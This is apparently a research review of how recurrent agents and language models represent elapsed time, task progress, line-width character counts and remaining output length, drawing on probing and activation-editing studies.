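The activity of the agent's 256 LSTM units oscillated. The first two principal components explained 56% and 28% of the variance, and the first had a period of exactly four frames. The units with the largest weights on the marking action oscillated most strongly. In a variant where a red frame signaled the start of the task, strong oscillation at the target frequency appeared only after that frame.

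With such short targets, an oscillator is hard to distinguish from a counter that resets. A counter that repeats 0, 1, 2, 3 has 80% of its variance at one cycle per four steps and 20% at one cycle per two steps, so its frequency spectrum would show the same main peak. If an agent acts on every fourth frame, its LSTM units must also carry some signal with a period of four, because the agent computes its action scores from them. With a target of 40 steps, a smooth wave would be easy to tell from a counter's steady climb and sudden drop.

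There is stronger evidence that the trained agent keeps time internally. It scored the maximum of 5 points per episode on a blank video, so it did not depend on visual landmarks, and it still scored 4.35 on random frames. But agents trained from the start on blank, constant or random frames failed to learn the task. Pednekar and colleagues infer that the agent extracts temporal information from coherent video during training and later no longer needs it. Since they trained only one agent per kind of video, all for the same length of time, the failures could also mean that learning is slower without varied input.

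### Waiting for a hidden oven timer

These studies used different tasks and networks, which makes their results hard to compare. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) offers a common benchmark set in a small grid-world kitchen. The agent puts an onion into an oven, waits for the soup to cook and delivers it. It can see that the oven is on but not how long it has been on.

In the first task, the agent may try the oven at any time without penalty, so pressing until the oven yields the soup is an optimal strategy that requires no timing. Agents without a memory did this, starting almost at once. Agents with 125 or 256 recurrent units usually waited first, although the reward did not require it, and they waited longer when the cooking time (4 to 24 steps) was longer. These agents used either an LSTM or a continuous-time recurrent network (CTRNN), a design closer to biological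 neurons. Their waits matched the cooking time only approximately, though the LSTM agents came closer.

The benchmark is also meant to detect agents that use their own movements as a clock. It counts how many different action sequences an agent produces during the wait when it starts from different positions. Varied behaviour suggests an internal clock, whereas an agent that repeats a single routine is probably timing by movement. The larger recurrent agents varied their behaviour more, but this is indirect evidence of an internal clock, because an agent could have several routines of the right length and Pednekar and colleagues did not examine the networks' activations.

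The second task does require timing. The soup cooks for a short or a long time, and the agent must take it to the delivery point that matches the cooking time. Among training runs that learned to deliver soup at all, those with 125 or 256 LSTM units passed in 98% to 100% of cases, the CTRNNs of the same sizes in 75% to 94%, and the memoryless agents in 8%. The memoryless agents did far worse than the one that timed itself with its gaze. This may be because the kitchen has at most 15 squares, which gives an agent few distinguishable positions to use as a clock.

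Even agents with a memory had difficulty timing several ovens at once. When two ovens started at different times, the success rate averaged 79%. With three ovens it fell to about 25%, and no agent reached the required level during training. A single component that rises and falls cannot store several start times, so the agent needs a separate record for each oven.

### When reward teaches an agent to keep count

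*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies a different kind of count. Its agents receive the remaining time as an input and must track the state of the task, so the hidden quantity is closer to a progress variable than to a clock.

In the simplest task, an episode is a sequence of zeros and ones. The agent chooses about half of them, and the rest are random. It earns a reward only at the end, if the number of ones is even. In harder versions, the sequence spells a binary number that must be divisible by k, so the agent has to track a remainder with k possible values. Because the rules are known, Allchin could calculate the best achievable success rate and use a linear probe to test whether the network encoded the true state.

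The recurrent network, which had 128 units, could hold the state. When Allchin trained it directly on the correct states, it predicted them perfectly, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. Training on reward alone was much less effective. With a weak learning algorithm, agents did no better than random play on the even-or-odd task, and the probe stayed at chance even after five times as much training. Proximal policy optimization, a stronger algorithm, did better, but less so for larger counts. For k = 3, the probe's gain over guessing in agents trained on reward alone was 99% of its gain in agents that also received the true state as a training target. This figure fell to 52% for k = 5 and 31% for k = 11.

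He then tested 153 randomly generated tasks. In 103 of them, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so the effect of an early event never disappears and the agent has to keep a running count. On 86 of these 103 tasks, the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. The same happened on 20 of the other 50 tasks, where some symbols merge states and recent events can be enough to determine the current state.

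Allchin proposes an explanation based on how reward reaches early decisions. In the even-or-odd task, a single later random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, so the final reward gives no information about an earlier choice. If the agent controls each later symbol with probability 0.5 and does not adapt to what it sees, the bound on the learning signal for a choice shrinks as 0.5^s, where s is the number of later steps. After ten steps, the bound is about a thousandth of its original size. An agent that adapts to later symbols can exceed this bound. The argument also does not apply to a plain step counter, because every symbol, random or not, advances it by one.

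For k = 5, Allchin added an observation that revealed the state on a tenth of the steps, and reward rose from 50% to 90% of the optimum. Many practical tasks offer similar evidence about the state, such as a visibly open drawer or a passing software test.

Agents did not always use the state that a probe could read from their activations. In five agents trained by the same procedure on a task that rewards sequences ending in 101, Allchin edited the activations along the probe's direction. Depending on the training run, the agent switched to the action appropriate for the edited state in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the five runs, edits along the probe's direction caused this switch no more often than random edits.

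Allchin also ran a small trial with Qwen2.5 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which had to act without writing out any reasoning. In the 3-billion-parameter model, before any further training, a probe decoded the remainder for k = 5 with a balanced accuracy of 0.61 in episodes of 8 steps, where chance is 0.20, but was close to chance in episodes of 24 steps. For all counts with k of 3 or more, training small adapters directly on the correct states recovered 48% to 62% of the possible improvement at 8 steps, but only 13% to 25% at 24. Larger models did no better at the longer length. Allchin made one training run per setting, so these figures are a lower bound on what the models could learn.

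Reward training of the 3-billion-parameter model was unstable. With k = 7 and 8 steps, five of six runs came close to the best possible reward, but none stayed there, and four fell below random play. One of the collapsed models earned only 6% of the optimal reward, even though the probe could still decode the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.78.

### A comparison with animals

Time cells also occur in animals, and Lin and colleagues note that one study found them in rodents even during a task that placed no load on memory. Animals also have cells that track progress. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) recorded from the medial frontal cortex of mice that had learned to visit four reward locations in a repeating loop. About 74% of the neurons responded to how far the mouse had come towards the next reward. A neuron that fired halfway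 did so on both short and long routes, and neither elapsed time nor distance travelled explained the pattern. Some of the cells fired at a fixed interval, measured in task progress, after a particular earlier step, but the cells did not explicitly encode progress through the whole loop. The units in the agents of Lin and colleagues mostly followed absolute time and did not stretch with the length of the stimulus. Part of this difference comes from the tasks, because a trained mouse knows where the next reward is, while those agents could not know how long a stimulus would last and so had no expected end against which to measure progress.

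### Models never rewarded for timing

The mechanisms found in these experiments lead to different predictions, which researchers can also test in models that were not trained to keep time:

| Change to the task | Internal counter | Oscillator with a fixed period | Position used as a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input goes blank | Keeps time | Keeps time | Loses the time |
| The agent is put back in an earlier position | No effect | No effect | The clock goes back too |
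| The interval varies between trials | Can adapt | Cannot adapt | Can adapt, less precisely |

As with transformers, an untrained copy of the network is a necessary further control.

The experiments provide much less evidence on whether a clock arises without a reward for timing. The closest cases are the memory task and the first oven task, which agents could solve without a clock. But those agents also learned to estimate discounted reward, which depends on the remaining time. Basic training to predict text or imitate demonstrations includes no such estimate. The nearest comparison is the separate action networks of Lin and colleagues, which did not estimate value and contained almost no ramping cells.

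Differences in scale and architecture also limit the comparison. Apart from the Qwen2.5 trial, the agents were small networks, most of them recurrent, and they timed intervals of at most 100 steps. Transformers can look back at earlier tokens directly, so they do not have to carry a count from step to step.

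## How a language model counts towards the end of a line

Language models learn from many documents with lines of limited width, such as emails, source code and court rulings. To predict where these lines break, a model needs some measure of how full the current line is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They traced the computation from the lengths of single tokens to the prediction of a line break, and tested its main steps by editing the model's activations.

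The model receives each token as an arbitrary number, unrelated to how many characters the token contains. It also has to infer the line width from the text. Suppose one line stops at 77 characters and the next begins with a five-letter word. With a space, that word would have brought the first line to 83 characters, so the limit must be between 77 and 82. Later lines narrow the range. By the third line, Haiku gave a high probability to line breaks in the right places at every width tested.

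Take a text with lines of at most 80 characters. The current line has reached 74 characters, and the likeliest next word takes up 9, including the space before it. Only 6 characters remain, so the line should break. Haiku computes each of the quantities in this calculation:

| Quantity | Value | Where Haiku represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far | 74 | At the current token, from the first two layers on |
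| Line width | 80 | At the earlier newline tokens |
| Characters remaining | 6 | At the current token, about a third of the way through the network |
| Length of the next word | 9 | At the current token, in late layers |

### From token lengths to a character count

In this task, elapsed time is the number of tokens since the last newline. The character count is closer to a progress variable, because it tracks how full the line is regardless of the number of tokens. Haiku starts with something like a token count and corrects it to get the character count.

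An attention head's weights on earlier tokens sum to 1, so if a head spreads them equally, position becomes harder to read from its output as the sequence grows. Gurnee and colleagues describe a way around this. Each token since the last newline gets a fixed weight α, and the newline gets the remaining weight but adds nothing to the output. If each token contributes in proportion to its length, the output is α times the number of characters. With α = 0.02, each character adds 0.02, so the output is 1.48 at 74 characters and 1.60 at 80. This works for up to 1/α tokens, here 50, after which there is no weight left to assign.

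Different attention heads in Haiku cover different parts of the line. One head in the first layer attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. After that, its output favours a count of about 40, which is eight tokens of five characters each. The head lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads make this switch at other points in the line.

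The result is roughly the number of tokens times an average length of 4 characters, plus a correction. If the 74 characters in the example come from 17 tokens, the product is 68 and the correction is 6. Five heads in the first layer together predicted the true count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers predicted it with an R² of 0.97.

### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve (a one-dimensional manifold), and the count increases along it. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in the averages. A single direction therefore doesn't capture the whole representation, although a linear probe fitted after the second layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

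The researchers also used a method that breaks activations down into millions of features. Each feature is a direction that is active on relatively few inputs. Ten of these features cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. Two or three are usually active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them.

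A curve has two advantages over a straight line. It can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without making the vectors for high counts extremely long. It also makes the count easier to compare with a limit. If the count and the line width were each stored as a single number, an attention head could only rescale or shift them and multiply them together. On a curve, it can rotate one to line up with the other. In a toy version, every count and every width is a point on a circle, each character turns the point by 2°, and the head turns the count forward by another six characters. For a count of 74, the two methods give:

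| Line width | Product of count and width | Similarity on the circle after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5,920 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 7,400 | 0.77 |
| 150 | 11,100 | −0.77 |

The product rises as the limit moves further away, so it cannot signal that the line is nearly full. The similarity peaks when exactly six characters remain. Haiku's curve uses more dimensions than a circle, which makes the peak sharper. Fitting so many points into so few dimensions also causes what the paper calls ringing, where the similarity between two counts drops below zero as they move apart and then rises a little again. These secondary peaks are weak, and the attention calculation suppresses them.

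The count is approximate. A second set of probes, trained to pick the right count out of 150, had a typical error of 5 characters after the second layer. In the example, an error of that size would put the remaining space anywhere between 1 and 11 characters, too wide a range to tell whether a 9-character word fits. The representation becomes more precise over the next two layers, but Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model handles the remaining uncertainty.

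### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token carries a representation of the length of the line it ends, which Haiku seems to compute in much the same way as the running character count. Haiku compares the count with this line width in attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. An attention head determines how strongly to attend to an earlier token by multiplying a vector computed from the current token (the query) with one computed from the earlier token (the key). In a boundary head, the query contains the character count and the key contains the line width.

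Before this step, the probe directions for a count and a width are most alike when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is about 0.25, where 1 would mean identical directions. Inside the boundary head, the similarity rises to almost 1, and the best match shifts to counts slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. Because the match depends on the difference between the two numbers, the same head works for any width. A random head from the same layer showed almost none of this pattern.

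One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain in the line. The first head produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. A second head's output varies most between 10 and 20 characters remaining, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs distinguishes these counts. It traces an evenly spaced curve, with 92% of its variance in two dimensions.

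The model then has to compare the room left on the line with the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, Haiku represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. The points where the word is longer than the room left all lie on one side of a diagonal line, so a single linear threshold can identify them. With 6 characters left, a 9-character word is the point (6, 9), and the line breaks because 6 − 9 = −3. A 4-character word fits because 6 − 4 = 2. A plane derived from average activations separated the places where real text had a line break from other places with an AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors occur because the model predicts a different next word from the one that follows.

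This account covers only the case of a single likely next word. Suppose the 9-character word has a probability of 0.5 and a 4-character alternative, which would fit on the line, has 0.3. An ideal predictor would transfer only the longer word's probability to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues compared Haiku's predictions at the ends of lines with those for the same text without line breaks, and they differed too much for the model to be doing this in general. They also leave open how Haiku handles words made of several tokens and how it combines the widths of several earlier lines.

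### Editing and disrupting the count

To test whether Haiku uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues edited it in a text with a line width of 50. The last line has reached 42 characters and ends with "also called". The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, and Haiku gives a newline a probability of 0.79. The researchers replaced the average activation for a count of 42, μ₄₂, with the average for some other count c:

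z′ = z − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They edited the count in three early layers, at the last two tokens, and kept the earlier token's count six characters behind. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Editing the later estimate of the characters remaining, within its two dimensions, also changed the probability of a newline. Unlike the lesions of Lin and colleagues, the edit to the count moves it to a chosen value, so it tests steerability much more directly.

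Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the dimensions that contain the count. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, and changed little elsewhere. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar deletion in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Deleting three dimensions at one layer raised the average error in placing a line break from 7.6 to 22.5 characters for lines 150 characters wide. Deleting three random dimensions had no effect.

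Knowing the mechanism also makes it possible to predict what will mislead the model. In files that record changes to source code, the characters @@ mark a place where a new count may need to start, and some of Haiku's counting heads attend to them as they would to a newline. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it too, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Haiku's answer also depended on the length of the text after the @@ when it was asked which of two lines was shorter.

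Most of the 180 character pairs tested lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and the newline remained the top prediction. The few pairs that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly code delimiters, including >>, }} and ||. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. Testing a probe only on ordinary prose would not have revealed that the count can restart at something other than a newline.

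### Replications in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing experiments on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The first column of numbers below shows the share of line breaks each model predicted correctly, and the last shows the share of variance that the first three dimensions of the curve capture.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for a probe | R² at that layer | First three dimensions |
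|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |

Most of the models have a smooth curve like Haiku's. GPT-2's curve is much less orderly, and the model rarely predicts line breaks. Size does not explain the difference, because the largest GPT-2 model scored 19.7% while the smaller Pythia-410m scored 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more, but did not test this.

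In the original study, a probe could already read the count very well after Haiku's second layer, while in the open models the best layer ranged from 3 to 18. Three dimensions were also enough for most open models, compared with six for Haiku. Todd and colleagues confirmed both differences in Llama-3.1-8B, where their probe did best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and three dimensions captured 96.8% of the variance.

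Some of this may come from how the experiments were designed. Gurnee and colleagues mixed line widths from 15 to 150 characters. T-Tech used only a width of 150, so the number of characters remaining was always 150 minus the count, and a probe could succeed by reading either. The boundary heads compute the characters remaining later in the network than the count, which might make the best layer for the probe later too. T-Tech also found that the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters in the stronger models, close to the line width. Repeating the analysis at another width would show whether that period comes from the model or the dataset.

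A probe's accuracy at reading the count is also a poor guide to how well a model uses that count. The two Pythia models have nearly the same R², but the larger one predicts almost twice as many line breaks. In Gemma-3-4B, the best probe reached an R² of only 0.49, although every Gemma-3 model that T-Tech tested predicted at least 63.9% of the breaks. T-Tech did not edit any activations, so for most of these models there is no evidence of which information they use, out of all that a probe can read.

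### How the curve forms, and what happens when training targets it

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines of one fixed width. The curve emerged fairly abruptly, as the model began to place line breaks accurately. Deleting the dimensions that represent the count had no effect early in training. As the curve took shape, the same deletion did more and more damage, making the model less likely to predict a line break.

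The change in the effect of deletion is useful evidence because position can be decoded to some extent even from untrained transformers, whereas this count became useful only as the model learned the task. Chaudhari links the transition to an escape from a saddle point, a region where the training error is almost flat but falls in a few directions, so training is slow until it moves along one of them. Starting from smaller weights delayed the transition. However, the line width never changed, so this model could learn a fixed threshold for the count. The experiment therefore does not show how a model learns to compare the count with a variable limit.

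Todd and colleagues reversed the usual order of research and trained the curve directly. They added a small set of adjustable weights to the first six layers of Llama-3.1-8B and trained these to move the average activation for each count v towards a point on an ideal helix:

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T), with T = 155

The training never scored the model's predictions. It used lines of up to 150 characters, and the test used lines of up to 300. The researchers compared the helix with several other targets:

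| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Evenly spaced points on a straight line | 8.4 |
| The count itself, read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The correct next token (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.6 |

With five or more earlier lines, the helix-trained model came within about 0.4 characters of the model with ordinary fine-tuning. Todd and colleagues regard the result as support for the mechanism that Gurnee and colleagues described. It does support the claim that a better count leads to better line breaks. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because training on the plain count achieved 90% of the helix's improvement, and even the helix in random dimensions achieved almost half.

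When Todd and colleagues copied just the three helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions at that layer recovered 68% of the improvement, so the training must have changed much more than the helix. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the lowest error but barely improved the fit to the helix (R² rose from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 for helix training).

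Moreover, deleting the three directions that the helix probes read had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. The deletion that tripled the error removed a different set of three dimensions, those in which the average activations for different counts varied most. Both sets contain the count, but the original model depends much more on the second. So even when a model uses a variable, a probe may read it from a direction that the model can do without.

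### Other limits and longer tasks

Language models also use this kind of mechanism for tasks other than line breaking. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. They found three attention heads at layer 18 whose combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length. These heads read the target from the token "-word" in prompt phrases such as "10-word sentence". Replacing the activations at that token with those from a prompt with a shorter target made the model more likely to end the sentence earlier, but only if they were replaced before the heads read them.

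The same attention heads also work when the model has to infer the target length. Dunefsky and colleagues showed the model two random strings of equal length, followed by the start of a third. The model normally predicted that the third string would be about as long as the first two. When the first two strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters, the researchers replaced the activations at their closing marks with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The predicted length of the third string then dropped to roughly that of the shorter strings. The count and the target lie on matching curves, as in Haiku, but two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study, so the two findings are not fully independent.

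The researchers searched ordinary text and found the heads' countdown signal near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells and cryptographic hashes, and throughout a haiku. They picked these cases by hand from strong activations and did not edit the model on every one, so the evidence that the model uses the countdown in these cases is weaker.

All of these sequences are short. A line of 150 characters is about 37 tokens, and accuracy already falls at modest lengths. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct almost always wrote sentences of exactly the right length when the target was below 11 words, but its errors grew with longer targets. When Todd and colleagues extended the range from 150 to 300 characters, the R² of the helix fit to the original Llama-3.1-8B's activations fell from 0.69 to 0.18.

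Longer tasks also lack the conditions that make this comparison possible. In a line of text, each token adds a fixed number of characters, and the model can find the limit by attending to an earlier token. When an agent repairs a program, one edit may finish the job or reveal more faults, and the text doesn't show how much work the whole repair will take. A boundary head would then have no stored limit to match against the count. If a user sets a budget of 50 steps, the text contains a limit, and a similar comparison becomes possible in principle. The agent would still need to count its own steps across thousands of tokens, and the budget wouldn't measure how much of the repair is done.

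## Whether language models represent how much output remains

When a model breaks text into lines, it can find the line width from the earlier lines, but an answer to a question usually has no such limit. The answer ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, and because the model samples each token from a probability distribution, the same question can get answers of different lengths. An internal variable that tracked the number of tokens left would therefore be an estimate of the model's own future output. Here each token is a step, the finished answer is an episode of length T, and the number of tokens still to come is the remaining time, T − t.

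Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, looked for such an estimate in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B). They used seven datasets. In two, the model has to count up or down between 0 and a given number, so the prompt determines the output's length. The other five contain grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU-Pro), problems that call for long reasoning (OpenThoughts) and trivia (TriviaQA). They did not run Mistral on trivia, which leaves 20 combinations of model and dataset.

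The study fits two linear probes to the activations of all layers together. The prompt probe uses only the last token of the prompt and predicts T before the model has written anything. The running probe uses each token of the answer in turn and predicts T − t. The study compares them with two baselines. The first is a constant, the median for each dataset, which is calculated from the test answers themselves so that no other constant could do better. The second is a countdown that starts from the prompt probe's estimate and subtracts one for every token written. If the running probe beats the countdown, the activations in mid-answer should contain information that the initial estimate did not.

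### Estimates made before the answer begins

For Llama on GSM8K, the prompt probe's average error was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always predicting the median. A regression on the prompt's length and words had an average error of 50.5 tokens, so half of the probe's improvement over the median can be achieved without looking inside the model.

Most of the remaining error comes from random variation in answer length. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten answers to each test question and found that an answer's length differed by 34.8 tokens on average from the median of the other nine. A predictor that sees only the prompt can hardly do better than that. The probe closes 69% of the gap between an error of 58.7 tokens and one of 34.8, while the surface features close 34%. Across the natural-language datasets, the prompt probe's error was between 57% and 88% of the error from always predicting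 the median length.

Evidence from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, is weaker than it first appears. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the number of reasoning tokens from activations at the end of the question, with correlations above 0.8 in models of several sizes. They interpret this as advance planning. But their questions came from MATH, which has five levels of difficulty, and these models reason for longer on harder questions, so the output of a probe that detected only difficulty would also correlate with length.

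Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found much less foresight across twelve tasks. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. On most tasks, their probe poorly predicted the total length of a chain of thought from its first few tokens, even though the probe was a small nonlinear network, which should find more than a linear one.

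Two tasks were exceptions for the specially trained model, and the prediction was reliable there. In one, the model determines whether a digit occurs an even number of times in a sequence. In the other, it finds the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list. The model works through the input item by item in both, so the length of its reasoning depends on the length of the input, which is visible from the start. The prediction was unreliable again in a third task, where the model is given the arrows of a graph in random order and determines whether they lead from one point to another. It follows the arrows one at a time, so the length of its reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are, which it could know in advance only by tracing the path.

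Other probes in the same study also found a short horizon. In the digit-counting task, a probe's probability for the correct answer was still 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and rose to 0.97 only after the last. When Xu and colleagues probed for upcoming tokens in the chain of thought, the correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy generally fell after that. Some of this accuracy may not reflect foresight, because common words are easy to guess. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore compares its probes for later tokens with a baseline that uses only token frequencies. On commonsense questions, early activations gave a hint of the final answer, but the hint was less accurate than the answer the model gave without reasoning.

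These findings are good evidence against a detailed plan, at least within a single chain of thought. Coding agents are a separate case because they also receive results from their tools. The findings are weaker evidence against a rough estimate of length. A person can tell that a problem looks like a page of work without knowing any of the steps, and the prompt probe's modest gains are about what such an estimate would give.

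### Revisions during the answer

The running probe can correct a poor first guess as the answer unfolds. For Llama, the average errors in tokens were:

| Dataset | Constant median | Countdown | Running probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
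| OpenThoughts | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Across all three models, the running probe beat the constant median in all 20 combinations. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 combinations, came within a token of it in two, and did worse in five.

But the countdown is a fairly weak baseline. Suppose the prompt probe predicts 200 tokens and the answer runs to 300. The countdown reaches zero at token 200 and stays there for the last hundred tokens. A predictor with no access to the content could avoid this mistake by using the elapsed time and the usual distribution of lengths to estimate how much remains once an answer has run past the initial prediction. Some of the running probe's advantage may come from this kind of correction. A fairer baseline would be the best prediction from the initial estimate and the step number together.

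In another control, Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the labels within each GSM8K answer and retrained the probe. Its error was 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for a probe trained on the true labels in the same run. The probe trained on true labels therefore tracks position within an answer, not just the answer's overall length. As with the shuffled labels used for π0.5, a model that contained only a step counter would also pass this test.

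The signal also appears in a larger model. On GSM8K, the running probe's error was 38% of the constant median's in Qwen3-32B, compared with 52% in Llama. The Qwen result comes from a single training run, and the two models belong to different families, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of size.

### Answers that never reached their end

All these figures exclude answers that were unfinished when generation stopped at 1,024 tokens, because their true length, and therefore their correct label, is unknown. The exclusion hardly matters for GSM8K, where it removed less than 0.5% of Llama's answers. It removed about 15% of answers on MATH, and 37.5% of training answers and 31% of test answers on OpenThoughts.

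Excluding answers that were unfinished at 1,024 tokens removes the longest cases and makes the remaining ones easier to predict. At token 900, no answer in the filtered data can have more than 124 tokens left, while one that the filter removed might have thousands. A probe can thus learn that a late position means a nearly finished answer, which is true in this dataset only because of the cutoff. As Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge, the results also cannot show whether a model's activations distinguish an answer about to end from one that will exceed the limit. Statistical methods for incomplete durations would keep the unfinished answers and use the fact that they lasted at least 1,024 tokens.

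### Transfer between datasets

If a model had one general variable for remaining output, a probe trained on one dataset should work on others. When tested on a different dataset, probes trained on natural language predicted better than always guessing that dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28 cases. Both were probes trained on counting up and tested on counting down, and none of the counting probes succeeded on natural language.

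Merzouk and colleagues suggest that the counting tasks allow a shortcut. Output length in these tasks depends on a single number in the prompt, so a probe can use any direction that correlates with that number, even one unrelated to length in other tasks. A probe trained on varied questions has to rely on a more general signal.

Even so, the transfer is limited. On GSM8K, Llama's running probe had an error of 38.8 tokens when trained on the same dataset, 63.6 when trained on MMLU-Pro, and 107.9 when trained on OpenThoughts. Always predicting the median gave an error of 70.2. The model may represent remaining length along different directions on different datasets. Or the OpenThoughts probe may find the right direction but make predictions that are all too high, because the answers in its training set are longer. Average error cannot distinguish these explanations, but the correlation between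 predicted and actual remaining length would help, because a constant offset does not affect it.

### The jump at "Wait"

Unlike the countdown, the running probe can raise its estimate. The clearest rise occurs when a model interrupts its answer with the word "Wait", often because it has detected a mistake. Llama never wrote this token in its GSM8K test answers, so Merzouk and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times across 45 of 1,287 answers. They compared each "Wait" with 100 other tokens at similar positions in answers with similar prediction errors.

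At "Wait", the estimate rose by 72.8 tokens on average. At the comparison tokens it fell by 0.7, close to the one-token fall of a perfect count. The estimate rose in 95% of the "Wait" cases and 48% of the comparison cases. Of the 7,938 different tokens in these answers, "Wait" had the largest average effect.

The jump may occur because the activations represent that more work is coming, or because the probe adds a fixed number of tokens for the word "Wait". The probe's input includes the embedding layer, where "Wait" always has the same vector, and the word tends to come well before the end of the training answers. The probe could therefore have learned to add about 73 tokens whenever the word appears. The test can't rule this out because the comparison tokens were all different words. One could check whether larger jumps precede longer continuations among the 55 cases, or insert "Wait" where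 no correction follows.

Even if the first explanation is right, the jump is a response to text already written. In an example the researchers chose to illustrate the effect, the estimate just before "Wait" was 71 tokens, when 803 remained. It then rose to 277. The earlier estimate did not reflect the long correction that was about to start.

### Progress through a chain of thought

For reasoning models, researchers have mostly predicted the fraction t/T instead of a number of tokens. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, collected reasoning on about 25,000 mathematical problems from each of three small models. They divided every chain of thought into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part each token came from. The best probes were right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and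 their wrong answers were usually close to the correct part.

The probe was less accurate on chains of thought longer than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers had kept out of the training set. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 21.2%. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, the same probe's accuracy fell from 30.7% to 13.1%. Its average error was almost three parts out of ten, worse than the 2.5 from always guessing one of the middle parts. A probe that relied on the token count would fail in this way, because the same count is a smaller fraction of a longer chain.

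Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also estimated progress from token counts alone, dividing the current position by the average length for the dataset, to see how much the activations add. On benchmark problems of up to 16,000 tokens, this estimate had an error of 18.5 percentage points for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 23.7 for Qwen3-0.6B. The best probes reduced the error slightly, to 15.7 and 19.2 points.

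Some error is unavoidable, because T is not settled until the chain of thought ends. To measure how much, the researchers stopped 500 chains of thought per model at six points each, generated eight continuations from every point and calculated t/T for each continuation. These values varied by 0.027 on average for Qwen3-4B and by 0.059 and 0.065 for the other two models. Prediction errors were much larger, so chance accounts for only part of them. Even a version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers trained to write its progress as a percentage was off by 0.161 on mathematics.

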